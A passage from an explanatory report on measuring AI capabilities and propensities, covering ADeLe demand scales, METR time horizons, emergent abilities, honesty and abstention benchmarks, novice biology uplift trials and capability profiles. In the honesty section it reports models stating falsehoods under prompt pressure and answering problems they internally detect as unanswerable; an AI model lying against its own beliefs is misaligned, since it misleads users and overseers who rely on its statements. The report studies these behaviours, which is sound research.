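The demand levels do as well as the fine-tuned model on known tasks and better on unfamiliar ones, as one would expect if they capture something general. But on new benchmarks, they do only 0.05 better than asking GPT-4o how hard the question is. The last row also casts some doubt on the idea that the 18 scales measure capabilities. Much of a model's success depends on how unusual an item is, how long it takes and how easy it is to guess, which are not skills. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence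 that benchmark designers often make items harder without demanding more of the ability they mean to test.

On new benchmarks, predictions worsened most for reasoning models. For o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks. The researchers attribute this to a shortage of very hard items and of items that combine demands in unfamiliar ways. Adding more of these items might fix the problem, but no experiment has shown this yet.

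Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports that the method predicts how models such as GPT-4o will perform on new tasks with about 88% accuracy. This figure appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on new items from known tasks. On new tasks, the AUROC was 0.85. AUROC is not the percentage of items the method predicts correctly.

### Objections to the scales

The scales come largely from research on people, with some ideas from animal cognition and AI. A task that is hard for people may be easy for a model, and vice versa. Few people can recite an obscure chemical constant, but a large model may have read it hundreds of times. Counting the letters in "strawberry" is easy for people but can be hard for a model.

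The link to people also fits some examples poorly. In the Sally–Anne test, a child watches Sally put a marble in a basket and Anne move it while Sally is away. The child then has to say where Sally will look for it. The preprint suggests this test may be at level 4 for modelling minds. By the rule of thumb, only about three people in 10,000 would then pass, but most five-year-olds do.

The ADeLe Team reply that the initial choice of scales matters little as long as researchers test how well the scales predict success. That standard is reasonable, and most of the scales do well by it. On 17 of the 18 scales, models did worse as the demand rose when tested on items whose highest demand was on that scale. The exception was reasoning about space and physical objects. The relationship was also weak for everyday knowledge, knowledge of the social sciences and modelling other minds. Zhou and colleagues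 attribute this to the benchmarks, which contain few suitable items for these abilities. Another possible explanation, which the present data can't rule out, is that the human ordering of difficulty doesn't hold for models on these scales.

The scale's units are also a problem. Zhou and colleagues intend an item at level 6 to be twice as demanding as one at level 3. In the preprint, they explain this as the log odds of success halving when the level doubles. In the two-parameter model, the log odds are a(θ − b). With θ = 4.3 and a = 1, they fall by much more than half, from 2.3 at level 2 to 0.3 at level 4. The scale can still put items in order and may have roughly even steps, but the curve doesn't support the claim that doubling the level doubles the demand.

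GPT-4o annotated the items and was also one of the 15 models under test, but this overlap probably doesn't explain the results. If GPT-4o had rated items as easy because it found them easy, its own results would be unusually predictable, and they were the most predictable of all. But GPT-4o was still the most predictable model when DeepSeek-V3 did the rating instead, and the overall quality of the predictions barely changed. On the items that people had also rated, GPT-4o's disagreements with the consensus had almost no relation to its own failures.

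The hardest items are still difficult to rate reliably. The researchers reported trouble rating some problems beyond their own expertise, and a model that can't solve a problem may also misjudge what it requires. The battery also has few items at level 5, where the strongest of the 15 models still succeeded fairly often. Some of these models have ability levels above 5, which depend on how the curve is extended beyond the data. The researchers fix the far end of the curve by assuming that success falls to zero at level 20. More recent models are far stronger than o1, so measuring them would require new levels and much harder items.

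Finally, nothing about the 50% point makes it the right place to measure ability. It is convenient because the curve is steepest there, but a hospital would hardly choose a model that is wrong half the time. For any other success rate p, the corresponding level is

θ_p = θ − ln(p/(1 − p))/a.

The model with θ = 4.3 and a = 1 succeeds 90% of the time at level 2.1. Changing the success rate can also change which of two models looks better. Suppose model A has θ = 4.8 and a = 1, while model B has θ = 4.3 and a = 3. A has the higher 50% level, but its 90% level is 2.6, against 3.6 for B. Someone who can check the answers and discard bad ones might prefer A, while someone who has to act on every answer should prefer B. Reporting the slope a along with the ability level θ would let both choose.

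For very weak models, the 50% point is only a rough estimate of ability. Zhou and colleagues calculate ability as the area under the curve from level 0 upwards, so that it can't be negative. With a = 1 and a 50% point of 4.3, the area is 4.31. With a 50% point of 0.5, the area is 0.97, nearly twice the 50% point.

### Time horizon

The evaluation organisation METR summarises a model's ability at software tasks in one number. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. If t is the human time and h is the horizon, the formula is a form of the two-parameter model,

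P(success) = σ(a(log h − log t)),

with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty. Unlike a level on a rubric, the unit is one that everybody understands. A horizon of five hours means that the model has an even chance at tasks that take an expert about five hours. It doesn't mean that the model works for five hours, or that it can do everything a person can do in that time.

METR (2026) found that horizons doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, or grew about 3.6 times a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, March 2026) put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours.

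The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks it can do, because if a model solves everything, any sufficiently large h fits the results. Also, only 5 of METR's 31 tasks of eight hours or longer had measured human times, and METR used estimates for the rest. With so few hard tasks left, small choices in the analysis matter more. When METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake, the horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%, while those of earlier models changed less.

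The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change how long they take to double. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between two people, would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

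Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and so appear as equal steps on METR's chart.

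The time a task takes also doesn't always reflect its difficulty, because a task can be long either because each part is hard or because it has many easy parts. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it has a 50% chance of finishing a task of 69 steps. If it improves to 99.9%, it has the same chance at 693 steps. Its horizon has grown tenfold, yet it may not be able to do any single step that it couldn't do before. ADeLe separates these cases by rating the length of a task under volume. Ten simple additions in one exercise have more volume than a single addition but demand the same level of quantitative reasoning. The ADeLe Team argue on similar grounds that one dimension explains and predicts too little. A single number may still be more useful than 18 for following progress in software over several years.

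METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), includes tasks that would take people much longer than those in the original collection, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that required judgement. For example, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, but METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon measured on programs that a computer can check is therefore poor evidence about work whose quality takes judgement to assess.

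### Whether abilities appear suddenly

Measuring degrees of ability also helps explain an older dispute. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. It listed dozens of tasks on which models scored close to chance until they reached a certain size, and then did much better. GPT-3 models, for example, abruptly improved at two- and three-digit arithmetic at about 13 billion weights. If abilities really appear this way, tests of small models give little warning of what the next large one will do.

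Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from the scoring rule. Suppose the right answer to a sum has eight digits, and a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all eight are right, which happens with probability p⁸.

| Chance that each digit is right | Average number of right digits | Chance that the whole answer is right |
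|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 | 0.4% |
| 70% | 5.6 | 6% |
| 90% | 7.2 | 43% |
| 99% | 7.9 | 92% |

A tester who counts correct digits sees steady progress from the first row to the last, while one who uses exact match sees almost none until p is well above 70%, and then a rapid rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by the number of changes needed to correct each answer, the improvement became smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the apparently emergent abilities on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under just two scoring rules. One was exact match, and the other gave credit for a multiple-choice question only if the right option had the highest probability.

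Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact match could hide gradual improvement. The two sides also disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Someone who needs the total of an invoice gains nothing from seven right digits out of eight, so for them the ability to add long numbers arrives over a fairly narrow range of model sizes. The smoother score shows that addition was already improving at smaller sizes and that a developer might have predicted the rise.

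Zhou and colleagues add that the choice of items can have the same effect as the choice of scoring rule. Suppose a model's ability rises in even steps from 2 to 6, with a = 2. On a benchmark whose items are all at difficulty 5, its scores would be 0.2%, 2%, 12%, 50% and 88%. On a benchmark with equal numbers of items at difficulties 1 to 5, they would be 30%, 50%, 70%, 87% and 97%. Only the first benchmark would make the ability seem to appear suddenly. A developer who relied on it would have little warning, because the model would score only 2% when its ability was already at 3.

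## Capability, propensity, knowledge and what users can do

In all the curves behind ability levels, a more able model succeeds more often, but some failures don't fit that pattern. Suppose a model has to choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these pay $10, $15 and $5, so the second is best. A model that avoids all risk will take the $10, and a reckless one will take the 1% chance of $500, even if both can work out the averages. They choose wrongly because of a propensity, a tendency to behave in a certain way, rather than a lack of capability.

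A capability is what a model can do, and a propensity is what it tends to do. Testers can show a capability by finding one set of conditions under which the model reliably succeeds, but to measure a propensity they need to know how the model behaves in ordinary use. A model that writes a threatening letter in one of every 10,000 ordinary conversations has very little propensity to write such letters, but it may be fully capable of writing them.

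### A curve with a peak

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, who define a capability as something that never lowers the chance of success, give propensities a curve of their own. Each task instance has a band of suitable levels, from a lower limit bₗ to an upper limit bᵤ. A model whose propensity is at level θ succeeds with probability

P(success) = A σ(a′(θ − bₗ)) σ(a′(bᵤ − θ)),

where σ is the logistic function from item response theory. The first σ is small if the model has too little of the tendency and the second is small if it has too much, so success peaks in the middle of the band. With r as half the width of the band and a as the ordinary slope, the other two terms are

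a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 and A = 1/σ(a′r)².

The corrections make the peak exactly 100% and keep success near 50% at both limits of the band. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues put the band for the gamble at −3 (extremely reckless) to 1 (slightly cautious). With a = 1, a model at −1 would always pick the best option, a model at 1 would pick it 54% of the time and a model at 3 only 4% of the time. Without the corrections, the model at −1 would pick it only 78% of the time.

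If a task has no upper limit, so that θ can never be too high, bᵤ goes to infinity. The second σ and A both approach 1, a′ approaches a, and the formula becomes σ(a(θ − bₗ)). This is the ordinary model of capability, with bₗ as the difficulty, so capability is a special case of the formula.

The shape of the curve for a single task can't show whether a tester is measuring a capability or a propensity, though. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to 28 propensities, from risk aversion to conformity, with 8,376 questions. By design, the suitable range on every question runs all the way to one end of the scale, so moving further towards that end never hurts, just as with a capability. The difference appears only across questions, because more caution helps on some and hurts on others, while better arithmetic never hurts on any of them.

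Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their model on four tendencies: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, being introverted or extraverted, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. They wrote about 350 three-option questions for each and kept them easy, so that few failures would come from a lack of capability. Their twelve language models came from six open families, plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. They used standing prompts to set how far each language model should lean in either direction, on a scale from −3 to 3. In 37 of the 48 combinations of language model and tendency, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9. Introversion had the poorest results, with only four of the twelve language models reaching 0.9.

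The more demanding test was whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. The researchers took 360 questions about short passages, half of which the passage doesn't answer, and trained a statistical predictor on the 18 ADeLe demand levels. Its AUROC averaged 0.676 over nine models. Adding the band for answering beyond one's knowledge raised this to 0.694. On six ordinary benchmarks, adding propensities made no significant difference for new questions from the same benchmarks, but raised the AUROC by 0.019 for benchmarks not used in training.

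These gains are small, even on questions chosen because the tendency should matter. One likely reason is that the 18 demand levels already include one for recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Answering when one shouldn't is therefore represented twice in the predictor, once as a missing capability and once as a propensity.

### Honesty and knowing when to abstain

Honesty looks like a clear case of a propensity, since a model may have the right answer and still give another. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests honesty separately from accuracy. It defines a model's belief as the answer the model gives consistently to neutral questions. The model is accurate if that belief is true, and it lies if it states something else under pressure from a prompt, such as a request for a press statement that would read better with a false figure.

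Among ten well-known models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often, in 27% of cases, and Grok 2 most often, in 63%. Across 27 models, the computing power used in training had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports a similar test in which larger open models were more accurate but not consistently more honest. All these models are from mid-2025 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but they show that models can become more accurate without becoming more honest.

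The negative correlation is partly a product of the scoring. Ren and colleagues count a lie only if the model has a consistent belief to contradict. Suppose two models each lie in half the cases where they have a belief. If the weaker model has beliefs in 60% of cases and the stronger one in 90%, they lie in 30% and 45% of all cases. The weaker model then looks more honest, although both are equally likely to lie when they have a belief. Honesty in this sense requires some capability, because a model with no belief about the poverty rate can neither report its belief honestly nor lie about it.

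Honesty also doesn't fit the idea of a band well, because a model can't be too honest on this benchmark. It could be too honest for other tasks, such as playing a spy in a story or helping to plan a surprise party. So whether more of a trait ever hurts depends on which tasks the tester includes.

Knowing when to abstain, or say "I don't know", is harder to classify. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets of questions that have no definite answer, for example because they rest on a false premise. Training models to reason made abstention worse by 24% on average, although that figure comes from only two pairs of models. Abstention declined while mathematics and science improved, which would be odd if abstaining were simply a capability.

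Other experiments suggest that the models often detect the problem and answer anyway. In *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models mathematics problems with missing or contradictory information. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell whether a problem was answerable. By the end of the reasoning, most classifiers were right more than 80% of the time. When the researchers interrupted models that were repeating the same reasoning and asked for an immediate answer, the models correctly abstained at some point in more than half of the cases.

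Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, then tried to change the behaviour with a single example. The problem is to find the price of a 36-minute call from a payphone, but the rate for the first 16 minutes is missing. A copy of the model with a two-sentence instruction to abstain from unanswerable questions served as the teacher, and the model without the instruction learned to match its probabilities. Neither copy received a label showing whether the problem had an answer. After ten rounds of training on this problem, Qwen3-4B correctly abstained on 86.1% of new unanswerable questions, including ones about history and graduate-level science, up from 47.0%. When Li and Gu trained on the same problem with the missing rate restored, the figure stayed at about 46%.

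If quick learning indicates a latent capability, Qwen3-4B could already recognise many unanswerable questions before the training. The teacher had no information that the model lacked. But the training also made the model worse on answerable questions, where false abstentions rose from 0 to 3.2% and accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.1%.

Psychologists have a way to separate the two components. Signal detection theory distinguishes how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart, the sensitivity, from how readily they say "yes", the criterion. With H as the rate of correct abstentions and F as the rate of false ones,

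sensitivity = z(H) − z(F),

where z turns a rate into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. For Qwen3-4B this gives about 2.9 both before and after training. The earlier value is rough, because the model made no false abstentions on about 340 answerable questions and the usual correction counts half of one. Still, nearly all of the change seems to lie in the criterion. Sensitivity is a capability, since being better at telling the cases apart never hurts. The criterion is a propensity, since a model can abstain too seldom or too often.

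Where the criterion should be depends on the cost of a mistake, as Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, stresses. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and an abstention counts 0, then a model that is right with probability p should answer only if

p > c/(1 + c).

With c = 0 the model should always answer, and with c = 9 it should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. Ravikumar points out that four widely used benchmarks, including GSM8K, give an abstention no more credit than a wrong answer, so developers who optimise for them have a reason to build models that always guess. Ravikumar also distinguishes this kind of abstention from refusal on safety grounds, where the model may well be able to answer correctly.

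### Whether knowing facts is an ability

A capability such as "virology" raises a different difficulty, because virology is partly a body of facts. In a 1945 lecture and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), the philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing that something is true. A poor chess player may learn every rule and maxim that a good player can state and still play badly. Ryle also argued that acting intelligently can't always require consulting a fact first. Consulting the right fact is itself an act that one can do well or badly, so it would require consulting another fact, and so on in an infinite regress.

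Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in "Knowing How" (2001). They argued that the regress never starts because people use what they know without consulting it, as when someone opens a door by turning the handle. On their view, knowing how to ride a bicycle is knowing that a particular way of riding is a way for you to ride, and grasping this fact in a practical manner. They also argued that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it, as when a pianist loses both arms but still knows how to play. Alva Noë answered in 2005 that such a pianist may keep the ability and lack only the conditions for using it, as a swimmer does on dry land. Critics have also suspected that grasping a fact "in a practical manner" just means having the ability.

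The dispute is still open, but both sides accept that someone can know all the facts in a textbook and be unable to do the work it describes. This is the important point for language models, because a developer who has shown that a model can recite virology has not shown that it can design an experiment.

Reciting facts is a capability under the informal definition. Answering factual questions about viruses, for example, is a type of task with a clear success condition, and a model that does it reliably has that capability. But the same fact can be used in many other tasks. Ren and colleagues give the example of a model that believes Paris is the capital of France. It should name Paris when someone asks for the capital, and it should also give directions to Paris when someone in the south of France asks the way to the capital. If it did only the first, we would have some reason to say that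 it had only memorised a sentence. The philosopher John Hyman proposed in 1999 that knowing a fact is the ability to be guided by it in whatever one does.

On the psychometric definition, knowledge of a field can itself be a capability, and five of the 18 ADeLe scales are fields of knowledge. But learning more of what people write about a field can lower a model's success if some of it is false. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Ren and colleagues recall that larger models at first did worse on it than smaller ones, because they had picked up more of the misconceptions, and that still larger models later reversed the trend.

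"Virology" in a profile is therefore best read as shorthand for a group of task types that draw on the same facts. Withholding those facts should affect all of these tasks, though a capable model may work some of them out or read them in the prompt.

### What a person can do with a model

A language model produces text, but many of the tasks that worry people are physical, such as growing cells in a dish. The worry is that a model could help a person do a task they couldn't do before. "The model can do X" and "a person can do X with the model" are separate claims, and neither follows from the other. A model may write a correct proof that its user can't tell from a wrong one. A user may also combine a model's partial answers with other sources to do something that neither the user nor the model could do alone.

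The second claim has to specify the user. In the notation for a full capability claim, it concerns P(success | U, M, T, B), where U is a person or group with a certain level of skill. Uplift, the usual measure of what the model adds, compares this probability with P(success | U, T, B), the same users' probability of success without the model.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) measured uplift on biology problems that people can solve at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, and 47 people who could program worked on longer coding tasks. With models such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, average accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

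On most of the benchmarks, the best model alone did better than people using models. In a test of molecular biology, models alone scored 49%, experts without models 33% and novices with models 25%. The novices may have done worse than the models they had access to partly because they couldn't always recognise a good answer. The main exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard general test, where people with models beat every model alone, but some participants had found its questions online.

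Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) studied the question in a real laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, gave them all four hours of training in how to use language models, and then randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models, while the other 77 could use the internet and the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

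Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a virus that biologists use to deliver genes, and measuring RNA. Together these tasks model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff gave the participants goals but no protocols, and the people who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was success at all three central tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

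| Outcome | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three central tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference was far from significant for the main outcome (p = 0.76) and just short of significance for cell culture (p = 0.059). The group with models did better on four of the five tasks, finished cell culture about six days earlier and got further at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. An analysis added afterwards that pooled all the tasks estimated that models raise the chance of success at a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62).

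This result does not prove that the models were no help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the much lower rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. For the main outcome, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with either a large reduction or a large increase. But the results make a very large benefit for novices unlikely, at least with these models.

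Tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that people learn by watching and doing, could explain part of the gap between the laboratory and the computer. Consistent with this, the participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. But the researchers had expected cell culture to depend heavily on tacit knowledge, and both groups found it easier than planned. DNA assembly was much harder, and there the models often suggested wrong sequences and materials. At least some of the failures therefore came from capabilities that the models lacked, and better models could remove those failures even if the users' manual skills stayed the same.

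For most of the trial, participants used systems such as o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. They had GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last few days. Current models are far stronger, so the trial can't show what a novice could do with one today. It also didn't require participants to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, all of which would make the real undertaking harder.

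The result is also specific to novices. A trained biologist would be more likely to notice a wrong DNA sequence before ordering it, and would know what to ask next. The same model could therefore help an expert much more than it helped these participants, or less if the expert could already do everything the model does well.

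## Capability profiles as sets and as lists of levels

A biologist who asks a model to check a DNA sequence relies on several of its capabilities, including its knowledge of biology and its ability to compare long strings of letters. Whether a capability profile helps the biologist depends partly on whether the profile is a set or a list of levels.

### The two forms

As a set, a profile is a subset S of {1, …, N}, and Roland and colleagues always include number 1, general text. If number 2 is virology and number 3 is cybersecurity, there are four possible profiles:

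- {1}: general text only
- {1, 2}: general text and virology
- {1, 3}: general text and cybersecurity
- {1, 2, 3}: all three

Each additional capability doubles the number of profiles, so N capabilities give 2ᴺ⁻¹ profiles. A profile's retain set contains the restricted capabilities it includes, and its forget set contains the ones it leaves out. For {1, 2}, the retain set is {2} and the forget set is {3}.

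A list gives an ability level θₖ for each dimension k, for example (1, 2, 4, 2). Anyone can turn a list into a set by choosing a threshold tₖ for each dimension and keeping the dimensions that reach it:

S = {k : θₖ ≥ tₖ}.

With a threshold of 2 on every scale, the lists (1, 2, 4, 2) and (0, 5, 2, 3) both become the set {2, 3, 4}, so you can't recover the list from the set. Eighteen scales with six levels each allow about 100 trillion lists but only 262,144 sets.

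A set doesn't record degree. A developer who records only that a model lacks a capability can't tell later whether it fell far short of the threshold or narrowly missed it, in which case the next version may well pass. A list of levels does record degree but is harder to act on, because someone still has to choose thresholds before deciding who may use what. Its dimensions also tend to be broad. A model with a level of 4 in natural science could know virology or only geology, and Roland and colleagues need to distinguish the two. A list of levels also leaves out the slopes of the curves.

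Neither form always determines which of two models is more capable overall. The profiles {1, 2} and {1, 3} each contain a capability the other lacks, and a model at (5, 2) is better than one at (2, 5) in the first dimension but worse in the second. Ranking such models requires weighting the capabilities or dimensions, and the weights depend on what someone wants to use the models for.

### Strengths, weaknesses and the soft minimum

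To predict whether a model will succeed at a task, a tester can compare the model's levels with the levels the task demands. Suppose a model with levels (1, 2, 4, 2) faces a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). If success requires meeting every demand, the model will fail, because the task demands level 4 in the second dimension and the model has only level 2. Comparing averages would instead predict success, since the model's average level is 2.25 and the average demand is 1.25.

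Each margin mₖ is the model's level minus the task's demand. The first and fourth dimensions are left out because the task demands nothing on them. The other two margins are 2 − 4 = −2 and 4 − 1 = +3. The logistic function σ turns their average, +0.5, into a 62% chance of success, while the lower margin alone gives a 12% chance.

A strength can make up for a weakness when it gives the model another way to reach the answer. A model that reasons well may be able to derive a formula it doesn't remember, but it can't use reasoning to recover numbers it can't make out on a chart. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, give similar examples for people. Someone who forgets to do things can plan around it, but someone with excellent spatial reasoning still can't drive without having learned the actions involved.

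They use a formula that covers both cases, the soft minimum:

z = −(1/τ) ln[(1/n) Σ exp(−τmₖ)]

Here n is the number of dimensions the task requires, and the chance of success is σ(z), apart from a constant that they add to z to fix the scale. The number τ, called the temperature, determines how much the weakest dimension counts. As τ approaches 0, z approaches the average margin, and as τ grows, z approaches the lowest one. For the task above, with the constant at zero, the results are:

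| τ | z | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (average) | +0.50 | 62% |
| 0.25 | −0.24 | 44% |
| 1 | −1.31 | 21% |
| 2 | −1.65 | 16% |
| Very large (weakest link) | −2.00 | 12% |

At τ = 1, the margin of −2 adds e² ≈ 7.4 to the sum and the margin of +3 adds only e⁻³ ≈ 0.05, so the shortfall dominates.

Because the formula averages over the demands, adding an easy demand can raise the predicted chance of success, although no task becomes easier by requiring more. If the task demanded only level 4 in the second dimension, the margin would be −2 and the predicted chance of success would be 12%. Adding the easy demand in the third dimension raises it to 21%. Averaging also means that five demands with margins of 2.2 give the same 90% chance of success as one. If the model had to meet each of the five separately, with an independent 90% chance each time, it would succeed in only 0.9⁵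 = 59% of cases. Multiplying the probabilities is a better rule for tasks like that.

### Profiles for the workplace

Prunty and colleagues wanted to help organisations decide which work to give to AI systems. They took 18 capabilities from psychology and wrote a six-level rubric for each, following the ADeLe method. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash then rated about 19,500 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. The two models' ratings hardly agreed on two of the capabilities, "attention and inhibitory control" and "prospective memory" (remembering to do something later), so the researchers dropped them. They merged the other 16 into eight dimensions because questions that demanded one capability often demanded certain others.

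Six systems from Google and OpenAI answered the questions. The table gives the average estimated level of the six on each dimension.

| Dimension | Average level |
|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 5.6 |
| Social cognition | 4.1 |
| Language | 4.0 |
| Information integration and control | 3.7 |
| Episodic memory (memory for events) | 3.2 |
| Action planning and simulation | 2.0 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.2 |
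| Object permanence (keeping track of things out of sight) | 0.3 |

The systems had similarly shaped profiles, and their levels differed more between dimensions than between systems. The main exception was planning, where Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 4.25 and the next best system 2.37. Comparing rows of the table is risky, though, because the levels are defined separately for each capability, and level 4 in one isn't assumed to be as demanding as level 4 in another. The estimates for the three lowest dimensions were also hard to separate statistically, and the questions were mostly text, which is a poor way to test how well a system tracks objects.

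Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1 after an experiment with 20 simulated systems whose profiles they knew. They generated answers from these profiles and tested how well their method recovered the profiles from the answers. The average correlation between true and estimated levels was 0.79 with plain averaging, 0.84 at τ = 1 and slightly higher at τ = 2, but the correlation for the worst-estimated dimension was highest at τ = 1. As they acknowledge, this is not evidence that real tasks combine their demands in this way, because they used the same rule to generate and analyse the answers.

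The other half of the comparison comes from questionnaires answered by 410 employees in six kinds of work, from warehouses to programming. Each employee picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, researching and building rapport. For each activity, the employee designed a "robot helper" by dividing 100 points among the five capabilities it would need most. Employees can judge which capabilities their work needs better than they can judge what an unfamiliar AI system will do, and their answers should stay valid when new systems come out.

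But how important a dimension is to an activity is different from the level the activity demands on it. The researchers score a system's suitability for an activity by averaging its levels, weighted by importance, so the score doesn't depend on the levels demanded. Suppose that only the second and third dimensions matter for an activity, and equally. The model at (1, 2, 4, 2) then scores (2 + 4)/2 = 3, whether the activity demands levels 4 and 1 or levels 1 and 1. It would probably fail in the first case and succeed in the second. The scores can help an organisation decide which systems to try first, as Prunty and colleagues recommend, but they don't give the chance that a system will do the job.

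Employees in all six kinds of work gave most of their points to the same few capabilities: planning, language, and semantic, working and procedural memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash second, while the other four systems had similar scores. Someone choosing among these systems would therefore have reached almost the same answer with a single number as with the eight-part profile.

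### One general factor or several

A single number summarizes a capability profile well if models that are good at one thing are usually good at everything else. Researchers test whether this is true with factor analysis of many models' scores.

Two early studies found different numbers of factors. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. These weren't independent, as Kearns (2026) notes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, because comprehension had a correlation of 0.51 with reasoning and 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests and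 found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the variance. But one factor alone fitted their data poorly, so they added a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing.

More recent work mostly finds one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on ten common benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzed the 96 model configurations on a July 2026 public leaderboard that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between two benchmarks was 0.79, and the standard test for the number of factors kept only one. Release date accounted for about half of that factor's variation.

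Four of the benchmarks imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service. Zhu then hid each of these four in turn and tried to predict its scores from the other 11 benchmarks. An average of the 11 explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. This improvement was small but statistically clear with simple linear methods. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the average did better than the three factors. So one number captures most of the differences between these models, and several probably capture a little more. The number of factors also depends on the rule for keeping them. Zhu mentions a study by Maimon and colleagues that used a looser rule and found eight.

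The general factor may be weakening. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that on four benchmarks it explained 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onward, when models that reason step by step appeared. With so few models, this is weak evidence of a trend. Krakauer also removed the general factor from five benchmarks and found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. An average of about −0.25 is expected whatever the models are like, because removing a factor on which all five benchmarks have nearly equal weight leaves remainders that add up to about zero. The negative average therefore doesn't support Krakauer's interpretation that models are specialising. Competition mathematics was still positively correlated with graduate-level science,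 and grade-school mathematics with programming, which is more informative than the average.

Strong correlations mean that some profiles rarely occur. If two abilities follow a bell curve and have a correlation of 0.79, only about 0.5% of models that are two standard deviations above average in the first will be average or worse in the second. If the abilities were independent, half would be. A developer who wants a model with much of one ability and little of the other will rarely get one from ordinary training.

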